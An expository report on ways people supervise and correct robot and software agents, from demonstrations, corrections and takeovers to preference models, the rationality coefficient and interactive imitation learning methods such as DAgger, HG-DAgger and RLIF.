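# Human correction and guidance of AI and robotic agents: the ways to intervene and how people choose among them

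## What it means to steer a learning agent

In this field, an agent is any robot or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a task. A person who supervises an agent while it works can change what it does at that moment, what it learns for later, or both. The supervisor may show it the task, alter part of its behaviour, rate an attempt, send it back to an earlier state or take the controls. Roboticists have worked on such teaching since the early days of programming by demonstration, in which a person shows a robot a task instead of writing code for it. Similar questions now arise for software agents, which mostly run on large language models and carry out many steps for a user, such as editing files or answering customers.

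*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) compares steering a learning agent to a tennis lesson. The coach demonstrates a stroke, watches the student try it, shows a better version, suggests a different angle and sometimes offers praise. A few instructions are enough for a simple task like plugging in a phone charger, but a hard skill needs this back-and-forth because neither coach nor student can work through every situation beforehand.

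### The supervision loop

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cup from a table and place it on a shelf. At each instant, its cameras and joint sensors provide the state, a description of where the arm and cup are and whether the gripper is closed. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns the state into the next action, such as a small turn of the wrist. One attempt, from the first reach until the arm places or drops the cup, produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way. Teaching the arm means changing its policy so that later trajectories are better.

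One way to get a policy is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The arm tries a movement and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The arm must also vary its movements, perhaps with a slightly higher approach or a slower release, or it will never find anything better than what it already does. This variation is called exploration. The arm settles on a mediocre movement if it explores too little, or keeps abandoning one that works if it explores too much. On a physical robot, each failed trial takes time and may break a cup. Somebody also has to write the reward as a formula, which is awkward when the task depends on taste, as when one household wants the cup set down gently and another wants it done fast.

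In imitation learning, the agent learns from a teacher instead. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, people first record examples of the task, and the policy then learns to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. When a robot arm trained this way strays slightly from the recorded path, it reaches a state that no example covers, acts worse there, and strays further. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lists this compounding of errors among the main weaknesses of cloning. The usual remedy is to collect human input in the states the learner itself reaches, which requires a person to be present while it acts.

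*RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for teaching robots to handle objects, follows this pattern. The robot learns an initial policy from human examples, then runs it while a person watches. When the policy fails, the person takes over by remote control and corrects the mistake, and the system adds the person's actions to the dataset. The robot then acts again with an updated policy, and the person has to step in less often as the policy improves.

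In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) count robot learning as interactive only if the person's input changes the robot's behaviour, the robot's behaviour changes what the person does next, and the robot gets better at the task because of the exchange. Not all teaching meets these conditions. Someone who records fifty examples of shelving a cup and then leaves has taught the robot arm something but has not supervised it.

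### The ways to intervene

Suppose the arm has not yet learned the task. Its owner gives a demonstration by moving the arm through the whole task by hand, or by driving it remotely with a joystick, while the system records. The arm can now do most of the job but tilts the cup as it nears the shelf. She can give a correction, which changes only that part, by pushing the wrist upright in mid-movement to show what the arm should have done. She can also give a negative mark, which tags the tilted approach as something to avoid. A negative mark carries less information than a correction, so the arm has to find a better approach by itself.

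She can also judge what the arm did without proposing an alternative. This evaluative feedback may be a score, a good/bad signal, or a preference between two attempts she has just watched. With guidance, she directs the arm's future behaviour without touching the controls, for example by indicating that it should go to the left of the lamp next, or by marking one good approach as the model for later ones. In a takeover, she takes the controls while the arm is moving, sets the cup down herself and perhaps hands control back afterwards. If an afternoon of training has made the arm clumsier, a fallback restores the behaviour she saved at noon and discards what came after it.

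These modes overlap. "Takeover" describes who holds the controls, while "correction" describes what the agent can learn, so a recorded takeover usually contains a correction. The broadest division in the literature runs between feedback on how to improve and feedback on how well the agent did, as *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) puts it. A preference falls on the "how well" side, since it ranks two attempts and leaves open what a third and better one would look like. (There are also formal models of what each kind of input implies about the person's wishes.)

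Some systems add adjustable controls. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, asked people with no experience of their robot to teach an arm minigolf, and gave one group sliders for exploration and speed alongside the other modes. In the cup example, the owner would turn exploration down once the arm began to reach the shelf reliably.

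### Rescuing an attempt and teaching the agent

An intervention can rescue the attempt in progress, supply data that change later attempts, or do both. If the owner steadies the arm by remote control when the cup is about to slip, she saves the cup. If the system also stores those few seconds of steering and trains on them, the arm should need less help at that spot next time. A takeover in *RoboCopilot* does both.

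A person can prevent an agent's mistake without teaching the agent anything. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) describes a driver who sees that her self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. She takes over and parks by hand. Her intervention doesn't change the parking system, so it will head for the tree again at the same spot tomorrow.

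A correction can be deliberately temporary. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for temporary changes and calls a lasting one a reconfiguration, partly because other people rely on the machine behaving as usual. Someone who adjusts an office coffee machine for one large cup should not change everyone else's coffee. Temporary changes can also be safer. Some truck drivers switch off a brake assistant because it brakes needlessly when cars merge in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. An override with a built-in time limit would prevent this. Similarly, the owner of the robot arm may put the cup on the table one evening because the shelf is wet, and she would not want the arm to learn from that. But if she has to make the same correction every day, there is a strong case for a lasting change, and the recorded corrections can serve as training examples. From here on, "intervention"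 covers both temporary and lasting changes.

Rating a finished attempt can teach the agent but can't rescue that attempt. In the minigolf study, participants watched the arm make two complete strokes before they could express a preference. Their answer could change only later strokes, and its weight faded as newer answers came in over the forty pairs. Similarly, a thumbs-down given after a cup has broken can change only what the agent does later.

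*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the cases by whether a person's input can arrive before the agent's action takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. If a system makes decisions overnight and releases them only after a morning review, the reviewer can still stop each one, but if it acts on them at once, the same review can only influence future decisions. A person supervising a robot arm rarely has hours to intervene, for example when a cup is falling, whereas a software agent can draft an email and hold it for review. Anyone setting up supervision therefore needs to know how quickly each control acts and whether the system keeps a record that it later trains on. If presses of a stop button aren't recorded, they can't help the arm improve.

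### Who decides when to intervene

In a human-gated arrangement, a person watches the robot arm and steps in when she dislikes what she sees. In an agent-gated arrangement (robotics papers usually write "robot-gated"), the agent decides when to stop and request help.

Kelly and colleagues proposed their human-gated method to address a problem with DAgger (dataset aggregation). DAgger asks an expert to supply the right action for states the learner reaches, but the expert has to do this without being fully in control. If the expert is steering a car that partly follows the learner's commands, the car seems to respond late, the expert's inputs get worse, and the arrangement can be unsafe. In the human-gated method, the expert takes over completely, so the car responds normally.

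With agent gating, the person doesn't have to watch all the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in novel or risky states. It classes a state as novel when several versions of its policy choose different actions, and as risky when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. For the arm, a mug of a shape it has never handled would be novel, and a familiar cup balanced on the edge of the shelf would be risky. An agent can also request something other than a takeover. Baraka and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it encounters a new tool.

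Human gating depends on a person noticing trouble in time, and people watch less closely once they trust the machine. Agent gating depends on the agent's estimate of its own competence, so an arm that is confident but wrong will drop the cup without asking for help. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the expert's takeover as a key factor in agent-gated training, affecting both the quality of the data and how much the policy improves. With either kind of gating, the person also learns about the robot. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that each moment when the robot needs help is a sign of what it has not yet learned.

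### In the loop and on the loop

Whether an agent can act without a person's input is a separate question from gating, which concerns when the person intervenes. A person is in the loop if a robot arm halts before every movement until she presses a button. She is on the loop if the arm moves by default while she watches with a hand near the stop button. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which nothing passes without her, and the person on the loop to a switch, which redirects a process that would otherwise continue.

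An approval rule and a veto rule lead to different outcomes when the human doesn't respond. If the owner falls asleep, the cup stays where it is under the approval rule but goes to the shelf under the veto rule. The two rules can otherwise look almost alike, and a well-known scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" directly next to "the computer gives the human limited time to veto".

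The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another, because the position depends on the decision, not the job title. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. She can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its thresholds beforehand. An agent-gated request can move someone watching a robot arm from on the loop to in the loop within a second, because the arm stops to ask for help and will not continue until she answers.

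Software agents come in both arrangements. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes agents that run a whole workflow while a supervisor monitors high-level indicators and may step in at any stage. In one commercial product, supervisors read customer-service chats live and can transfer a conversation to a human colleague. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) says this kind of supervision scales better than direct participation, which is plausible because one person can monitor many chats but cannot approve every sentence in them.

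Other agents ask for approval as they go, but this often does not give people tighter control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further and says that routine approval provides no oversight at all. Baum and Laux would still place the person who clicks "yes" without reading in the loop, because the agent cannot proceed without the click. They treat whether she exercises any judgement as a separate question. The distinction is useful because it allows for a person in the loop who controls very little and a person on the loop who controls a good deal.

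"Human in the loop" is also used more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where the person's input becomes training data. In the machine-learning sense, someone who labels pictures for a classifier is "in the loop" without approving anything. From here on, the phrase means that the agent needs the person's approval to proceed.

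### Correction, guidance and fallback

Celemin and colleagues complain that the field's terminology is neither clear nor unified, and three of its most common words can mislead readers who move between studies.

Baraka and colleagues use "correction" for feedback that points out an error and suggests how to fix it. Beierling and colleagues use it for a click on an eraser button, which marks a movement as one to avoid without suggesting an alternative. A statement that people "corrected the robot often" could therefore mean that the owner straightened the arm's wrist twenty times or that she expressed disapproval twenty times. In this report, a correction always shows the better behaviour, and a click on the eraser button is called a negative mark.

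The use of "guidance" is even less consistent. In the minigolf study it means marking a movement as a reference for later ones. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, use "kinesthetic guidance" for moving the arm by hand, which is a form of demonstration. Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, use the word for feedback on how the agent's state should change, such as moving the gripper higher, which is a form of correction. This report uses "guidance" in a sense close to the minigolf study's, to mean input about what the agent should do next or which example it should follow, given without controlling it directly.

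In this report, "fallback" means returning to an earlier state, which can be confused with saving that state. Participants in the minigolf study could save a movement as a fallback and load it later. Saving already had an effect, because the system treated the saved movement as guidance. Loading it discarded the progress made since, but exploration stayed at its reduced level. It also matters what is restored, because returning the arm to its noon policy does not repair a broken cup, and restoring a software agent's files does not change the policy that damaged them.

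## What each way of intervening tells the agent

If a robot arm tilts a cup while carrying it to a shelf, its owner can push the wrist upright, press a thumbs-down button or stop the arm. Pushing the wrist gives the arm the most information, but it also requires the most from the owner, who has to stand within reach and know the correct wrist angle. Whoever chooses which controls to offer has to balance how much the agent can learn from each one against how much the person has to do.

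### The modes side by side

The table compares the modes in the cup example. A mode counts as judging if the person says how good some behaviour was, and as instructing if she indicates what to do. Stopping the arm has its own row because, unlike a takeover, it doesn't show the agent how to continue. The entries for skill and effort are rough, since a good interface can make a hard mode easy.

| Mode | Timing | Judges or instructs | Share of the trajectory | Skill and effort | Does the effect last? |
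|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Before the agent acts, or between attempts | Instructs | All of it | She must be able to do the task through the robot | Yes, once the agent trains on it |
| Correction | Usually during the act | Instructs | One part | She must notice the fault and know the remedy | Only if the system learns from it |
| Negative mark | During or after | Judges | The marked movement | She only has to recognise a bad movement | Yes, if the system keeps the mark |
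| Rating or good/bad signal | Usually after | Judges | Usually a whole attempt | Little skill, but she has to watch | Yes, through later attempts |
| Preference | After two attempts | Judges | Two whole attempts | Little skill, but twice the watching | Yes, through later attempts |
| Guidance | Before the next movement or attempt | Instructs | The next stretch, or a whole attempt that serves as a model | She must know what should come next, but need not steer | A single direction expires, while a stored model lasts |
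| Takeover | During | Instructs | From the moment she takes over until she hands back | Quick reactions and skill at the controls | Only if the system trains on the recording |
| Stop | During | Judges | Everything the agent had still to do | Almost no skill, but constant attention | Only if the system learns from it |
| Fallback | After | Judges | Everything since the save | Little, provided she saved a good version | Yes, until further training changes the policy |

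The last column depends on the software as much as on the mode. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that in most research on physical corrections, the corrections changed the robot's path but not its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* adapts a coarser scheme from Celemin and colleagues, splitting both corrective and evaluative feedback into absolute and relative kinds. "Hold the gripper 15 centimetres above the table" is an absolute correction and "higher" is a relative one. "Seven out of ten" is an absolute evaluation and "better than the last attempt" is a relative one.

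*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) writes the two kinds of correction as formulas. Let aʳ be the robot's action, h the person's input, and aʰ the action the input implies. For an absolute correction, aʰ = h. For a relative correction, aʰ = aʳ + e·h, where h is only a direction and e is a small step size that the designer fixes in advance. If the gripper is at a height of 10 centimetres, should be at 15, and moves 1 centimetre per step, the person has to signal "higher" five times. The first signal implies a height of 11 centimetres, which is better than 10 but still wrong, so a system that treated it as correct would learn the wrong height.

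Relative corrections become more attractive as the robot gets more joints. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand, has 20 separately driven movements, so an exact correction would mean setting 20 numbers. Fewer numbers can be enough, because people move their fingers in coordinated patterns. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes work in which five dimensions were enough to represent the relevant grasps.

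Celemin and colleagues also distinguish feedback on single steps from feedback on whole attempts. If the owner prefers the second of two attempts, her choice doesn't show whether she liked the grip, the route or the soft landing. Pressing a thumbs-up as the cup touches the shelf gives the arm better evidence of what she meant.

### How much one answer can carry

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) classifies ways of teaching an agent by what the person sees and how she can answer. It uses four measures: how many of the agent's actions she has to look at, how many items she gives in return, how finely she can choose where to intervene, and how many different answers she can give. If an attempt has T steps, a person using a good/bad button looks at T actions and gives one of two answers. A person stating a preference between two attempts looks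 at 2T actions and also gives one of two answers. A person giving a demonstration sees no actions beforehand but supplies all T herself.

The four resulting groups are "Showing" (demonstrations), "Categorizing" (labels and good/bad signals), "Sorting" (preferences and rankings), and "Evaluating" (corrections and critiques). In a critique, the person marks good or bad stretches of an attempt. The name "Evaluating" is confusing because Celemin and colleagues class ratings, not corrections, as evaluative.

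The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can convey. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If there are K possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂(K) bits on average. A good/bad button therefore carries at most log₂(2) = 1 bit per press. If the owner can say "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward", "back" or "stop", each instruction carries at most log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 bits. A preference between two attempts also carries at most 1 bit, even though she has to watch two attempts rather than the one she would watch to give a rating. There are 120 ways to rank five attempts, so a ranking carries at most log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits.

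Demonstrations can carry far more information. With four possible controls at each of 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible demonstrations, so one demonstration can carry up to 200 bits. Most of those bits don't help the arm learn what the owner wants, because neighbouring steps are usually alike and some of the variation comes from a trembling hand. Simple signals can also carry much less than their maximum. An owner who presses "good" after 90% of attempts conveys at most about 0.47 bits per press, because the arm could have guessed most of her answers. Koppol and colleagues cite evidence that people do lean towards positive ratings.

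In an online study by Koppol and colleagues, having more possible answers did not always make feedback harder to give. They had expected that it would, and tested this with 144 people, half working with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. Demonstrations offered by far the most possible answers but were among the easiest to give, perhaps because people steering a spacecraft don't consider every path it could take. The "Evaluating" task, which asked people to mark the best part of a flight or the part of an image that justified its caption, felt hardest in both halves of the study.

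This doesn't show that a demonstration is easier than a correction on a real robot. The researchers tested "Evaluating" only through this marking task, without anyone pushing a robot's arm, and their demonstrators used a few keys in a short game. The measures of effort also conflicted. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and the researchers took slow reactions as a sign of a heavy mental load. But in the caption task, people reacted fastest during the activity they rated hardest, possibly because it took longer and gave them more chances to respond to the circle.

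### Reading a choice as evidence about the goal

Counting the possible answers leaves out what they mean. A thumbs-down and a press of the stop button can each be one choice out of two, but the agent should draw different conclusions from them. Jeon and colleagues offer a general method for drawing such conclusions, called reward-rational implicit choice. It treats what a person does to the agent as a choice among options and assumes she tends to choose what serves her goal. To apply it, the designer has to decide which options the person had and what robot behaviour each one stands for.

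For a preference, the person chooses between the two attempts she watched. For a demonstration, she chooses among all the trajectories she could have shown. For a correction, she chooses among all the pushes she could have given, and each push represents the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point. With a stop button, she can press it, which represents the path so far followed by staying still, or do nothing, which represents the full planned path.

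The meaning of a good/bad signal is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward and punish robots relative to what they expected. They therefore read "bad" to mean that the behaviour the person expected would have been better, even if the robot never saw that behaviour. With spoken guidance, the person chooses among the things they could have said. "Do not go into the water" is compatible with not moving at all, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so.

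The same reading shows what each mode leaves out. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug on the floor. A person's preference between two routes that both reach the goal can show that she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not whether she cares about the goal. A demonstration shows whether she cares about the goal, because she could have led the robot somewhere else. A correction midway gives the robot information about the rug but not the goal, since every corrected route still ends there.

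The method needs a formula for how people choose. Write θ for the person's goal and r(c, θ) for the reward of option c under that goal. The probability that she chooses c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ that she had. The number β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably she picks good options.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. They assume that her choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would fit this assumption, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no further assumptions about her. This means maximising −Σ p(c) log p(c) while holding the average reward fixed and making the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative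 for each option to zero gives −log p(c) − 1 + β · r(c) + λ = 0, where β and λ are the multipliers for the two conditions, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)). β is larger when her average shortfall ε is smaller.

For example, suppose the arm starts with two equally likely goals, and β is 1. Under goal A, the owner wants the cup upright all the way, so correcting the tilt is worth 2 to her and leaving the arm alone is worth 0. Under goal B, she mainly wants the arm to finish quickly, so correcting is worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth 1.

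- Under goal A, she corrects with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88.
- Under goal B, she corrects with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72 = 0.27.

She corrects the arm, which raises the probability of goal A from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77 by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. A second, independent correction would raise it to 0.91.

If she had left the arm alone, its probability for goal A would have dropped to 0.14. Her silence would be stronger evidence than her correction because staying silent under goal A would leave her worse off by 2, while correcting needlessly under goal B would leave her worse off by only 1. On average, her choice removes about 0.30 bits of the arm's uncertainty, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two options.

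### What beta assumes about people

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which is a reasonable first guess about a careful supervisor. The value of β strongly affects how much the agent infers from a correction. In the cup example, one correction raises the probability of goal A to only 0.57 if β is 0.2, but to 0.95 if β is 3.

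An agent that overestimates β gives too much weight to people's slips. Suppose the owner wants goal B but handles the controls so carelessly that her true β is 0.2. She will correct the arm about 45% of the time anyway. After one such slip, an arm that assumes β = 3 assigns 95% probability to the wrong goal.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so a designer who is unsure of β is safer guessing low. They simulated people who taught an agent what to seek and avoid on a grid, and compared a fixed β of 1 with a β fitted to the simulated person's answers. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the fixed one when the person was very noisy. They also show mathematically why overestimating is worse. If the person never errs,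 the true goal remains one of the best explanations of her behaviour whatever β the agent assumes, but once she errs, the likelihood of the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Errors that always go in the same direction are harder to handle. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were shortsighted, people who attended mainly to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β helped with the first two, though the agent often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. It didn't help with optimism. An owner who keeps expecting the arm to right the cup by itself will step in too rarely, and a model that allows only for random errors can't represent that.

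Fitting β also takes extra work. For each kind of feedback, the researchers collected 20 answers about goals the agent already knew. In practice, an owner would have to answer as if she had a particular goal, so that her answers could be compared with it.

The evidence from real people is thinner. Ghosal and colleagues ran a study with seven participants, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. That is encouraging for fitting β, but a study of seven people on a grid can't establish that the formula describes how anyone supervises a robot. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of people like the exponential formula, known technically as the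 Boltzmann distribution, are too simple, and they call for more realistic ones for both designing and evaluating algorithms. The problem is easiest to miss in evaluation, because simulated people who follow the formula can't reveal where real people depart from it.

The list of options can also be wrong, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If the designer of the cup-carrying arm counts a push from the left and a push from the right as two separate options of equal value, the same push from the owner raises the probability of goal A to only 0.69 instead of 0.77. The formula also assumes that she considered her options. If she was on the phone while the cup tilted, the arm would still treat her silence as approval and lower the probability of goal A to 0.14.

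### Combining modes, and the choice between them

Because the formula puts every mode on the same scale, an agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. After the correction has raised the probability of goal A to 0.77, the owner might compare two attempts and prefer the one that is better by 1 under goal A and worse by 1 under goal B. This preference raises the probability of goal A to 0.96 if β for preferences is 2, but only to 0.84 if β is 0.5. β probably differs between modes, since someone who struggles to steer the arm may find it easy to say which of two attempts looked better.

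The two groups of researchers disagree about which mode teaches the agent most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations taught the agent most early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But those simulations assumed that every answer was free of error. Ghosal and colleagues allowed for mistakes and found that comparisons taught the agent more than demonstrations when people were very noisy, even with the same β for both. A careless demonstrator can produce a huge number of different trajectories, many of which reveal little about her goal, whereas either choice from a well-chosen pair is informative. Starting with demonstrations and moving to comparisons later therefore suits people who demonstrate well, but not those who struggle with the controls.

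Many methods for combining modes also need a list of what the person might care about, such as the cup's angle and its distance from the table, and learn only how much each item matters. If the owner cares about the noise of the cup landing and noise isn't on the list, the arm cannot represent her goal however much feedback she gives. Mehta and Losey remove the need for a list in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They train a neural network to score the person's input above slightly altered versions of it, for example her demonstrated path above a wobblier copy. They report more accurate learning than earlier methods in simulations and a user study, particularly on unexpected tasks.

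For the modes that instruct the agent, *From Action Labels to Sets* stores each piece of feedback as a pair of actions, the one the robot took and the one the person's input implies. Takeovers and small nudges then share one format, and the agent can use them without inferring a goal. A thumbs-down or a preference doesn't fit this format because neither specifies a better action.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the goal is known. This fails when several controls are available. If a robot arm's only control is a stop button, pressing it means that stopping was better than letting the arm continue. If the owner could also have pushed the arm onto a better path, pressing stop suggests that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback the "meta-choice" and model the person's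 decision in two stages. She first picks a type, favouring those that tend to produce good results for her goal, and then picks an option within it. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, β₀.

In a simulation that tested this, a robot headed for a goal near lava, and a simulated person could stop it or correct it. When every available correction led through lava, she tended to stop the robot, and a robot that considered the corrections she hadn't used became more confident that lava was bad. When a correction was the better choice, the robot learned from her not pressing stop that reaching the goal mattered to her. In both cases, the extra inference led to better behaviour on new grids, and the advantage grew with β₀.

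The extra inference did harm when the simulated person picked modes at random. A robot that assumed she had chosen deliberately formed badly distorted beliefs and behaved worse. When she chose with at least moderate care, a wrong β₀ distorted its beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that an agent should ignore the choice of mode if the person is poor at making it. An example would be an owner who always hits stop because it is the nearest button.

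## Training an agent from demonstrations and takeovers

Demonstrations and takeovers both produce a record of what a person did with the controls. The simplest way to learn from this record is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to copy the person's actions and can be enough for short, easy tasks. Later methods differ mainly in how they collect human actions from states that the first demonstrations missed, and in how they use those actions.

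### Why copying errors compound

Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, which relies on new examples resembling the training examples. This assumption is reasonable for a network that labels photographs, since mislabelling one has no effect on the next, but it fails for a robot arm because each movement changes what the arm's cameras record next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert. Let T be the number of steps in an attempt, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy makes a mistake in a state taken from the demonstrations. If each step receives a penalty between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), the cloned policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

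T is squared because it enters the calculation twice. Suppose the arm gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Each of the T steps has a chance of at most ε of being the first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total penalty over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the limit guarantees nothing for a policy that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time. An arm that never recovered from a mistake would spend about 37 of its 100 steps lost, on average. In a 10-step attempt, it would spend about half a step lost, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the lost steps by about seventy. Ross and colleagues also point to problems in which the penalty does grow with the square of T, so a better proof could not remove that growth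 from the limit in general.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, changes where the training examples come from. It works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy her.
2. The policy runs, and the expert says what she would have done in each state it visits.
3. The system adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
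4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the robot part of the time, with a weighted random choice at each step between the expert's action and the policy's. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. The expert's share of control must shrink towards zero over the rounds. In practice, the simplest version, in which the expert controls the robot only in the first round, often worked best.

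For a policy trained this way, ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. The limit also depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. To prove the uTε part, Ross and colleagues compare attempts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Raising t from 0 to T hands the attempt to the learner one step at a time. At each step, the learner differs from the expert with probability ε, and each difference adds at most u, so T steps add at most uTε.

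With T = 100 and ε = 0.01 again, and ignoring the constant, Tε = 1 and the limit is u. If the owner of the cup-carrying arm could undo any tilt at a cost of 3, the extra cost would be at most 3, compared with 100 for cloning. But if a mistake smashes the cup, even a perfect expert can't repair it, so u can be as large as T and the limit goes back to 100. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable.

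The comparison also slightly favors DAgger because the two values of ε may differ. DAgger's policy has to match the expert both in the states the expert visits and in those the policy's own mistakes lead to, which may be harder for the network to fit. The guarantee also requires an expert who can keep labelling through every round, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

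### Letting the person take over

That last requirement is awkward for human experts, who label badly when they aren't in control. HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, replaces the labelling with takeovers. They tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road:

1. A human driver supplied 10,000 labelled steps, from which the first policy learned by cloning.
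2. The policy drove while the expert watched.
3. When she judged that the car had entered an unsafe state, she turned the steering wheel, which gave her full control.
4. She steered back to safety, and the system recorded only this stretch.
5. She pressed a button to hand control back to the policy.
6. After about 2,000 new labels, the system added them to the old data and trained a new policy. It did this five times.

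The new data consist entirely of recoveries, which the original demonstrations lack. But the method stores nothing from the stretches where the policy drove well, and it doesn't record the policy's action just before the takeover as a mistake.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. DAgger became erratic in later rounds as the expert's share of control fell, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag made the expert's labels worse. They also tested all three methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. These tests covered only five obstacle layouts, and the researchers warn against reading much into them.

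The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt". As in the agent-gated ThriftyDAgger, the policy consisted of several networks, and doubt was how much they disagreed. The researchers measured it each time the expert stepped in and set the threshold at the average over the last quarter of the takeovers. Simulated cars that started in states above the threshold collided 12 times as often as cars that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often.

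### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

An agent that only copies a person is unlikely to become better than that person. Reinforcement learning can produce a better agent because the reward scores results, whoever produced them. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state, counting later rewards for less. Training then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the critic can train on them repeatedly. With a suitable algorithm, the critic can learn from steps that a person chose as well as from the agent's own.

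Suppose the arm tilts the cup at step 40, and the owner steers it from step 41 to step 50. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to train the arm's policy on events like this. HG-DAgger copies the owner by making her ten actions more likely in the states where she took them. Training can also combine copying with reinforcement learning by adding a cloning term. This helps if she steers well, but it also pulls the policy towards her mistakes.

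*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the takeover as a sign that the arm did something wrong just before it. The only reward is −1 at step 40 and 0 at every step without a takeover, so the policy learns to avoid behavior that makes the owner step in. The rationale is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. For example, if a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than learn to slam on the brakes.

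Their simulations support this when the expert is poor. On a two-legged robot walking task, scored so that a good reference expert gets 100, RLIF trained a policy that scored 103 using interventions from an expert who scored about 20. HG-DAgger scored 12 with the same expert. But the timing of the interventions mattered, because RLIF scored only 19 when this expert intervened at random moments. With a strong expert, copying could also do as well as RLIF. A version of HG-DAgger with random interventions on 85% of steps scored 113, against 109 for RLIF.

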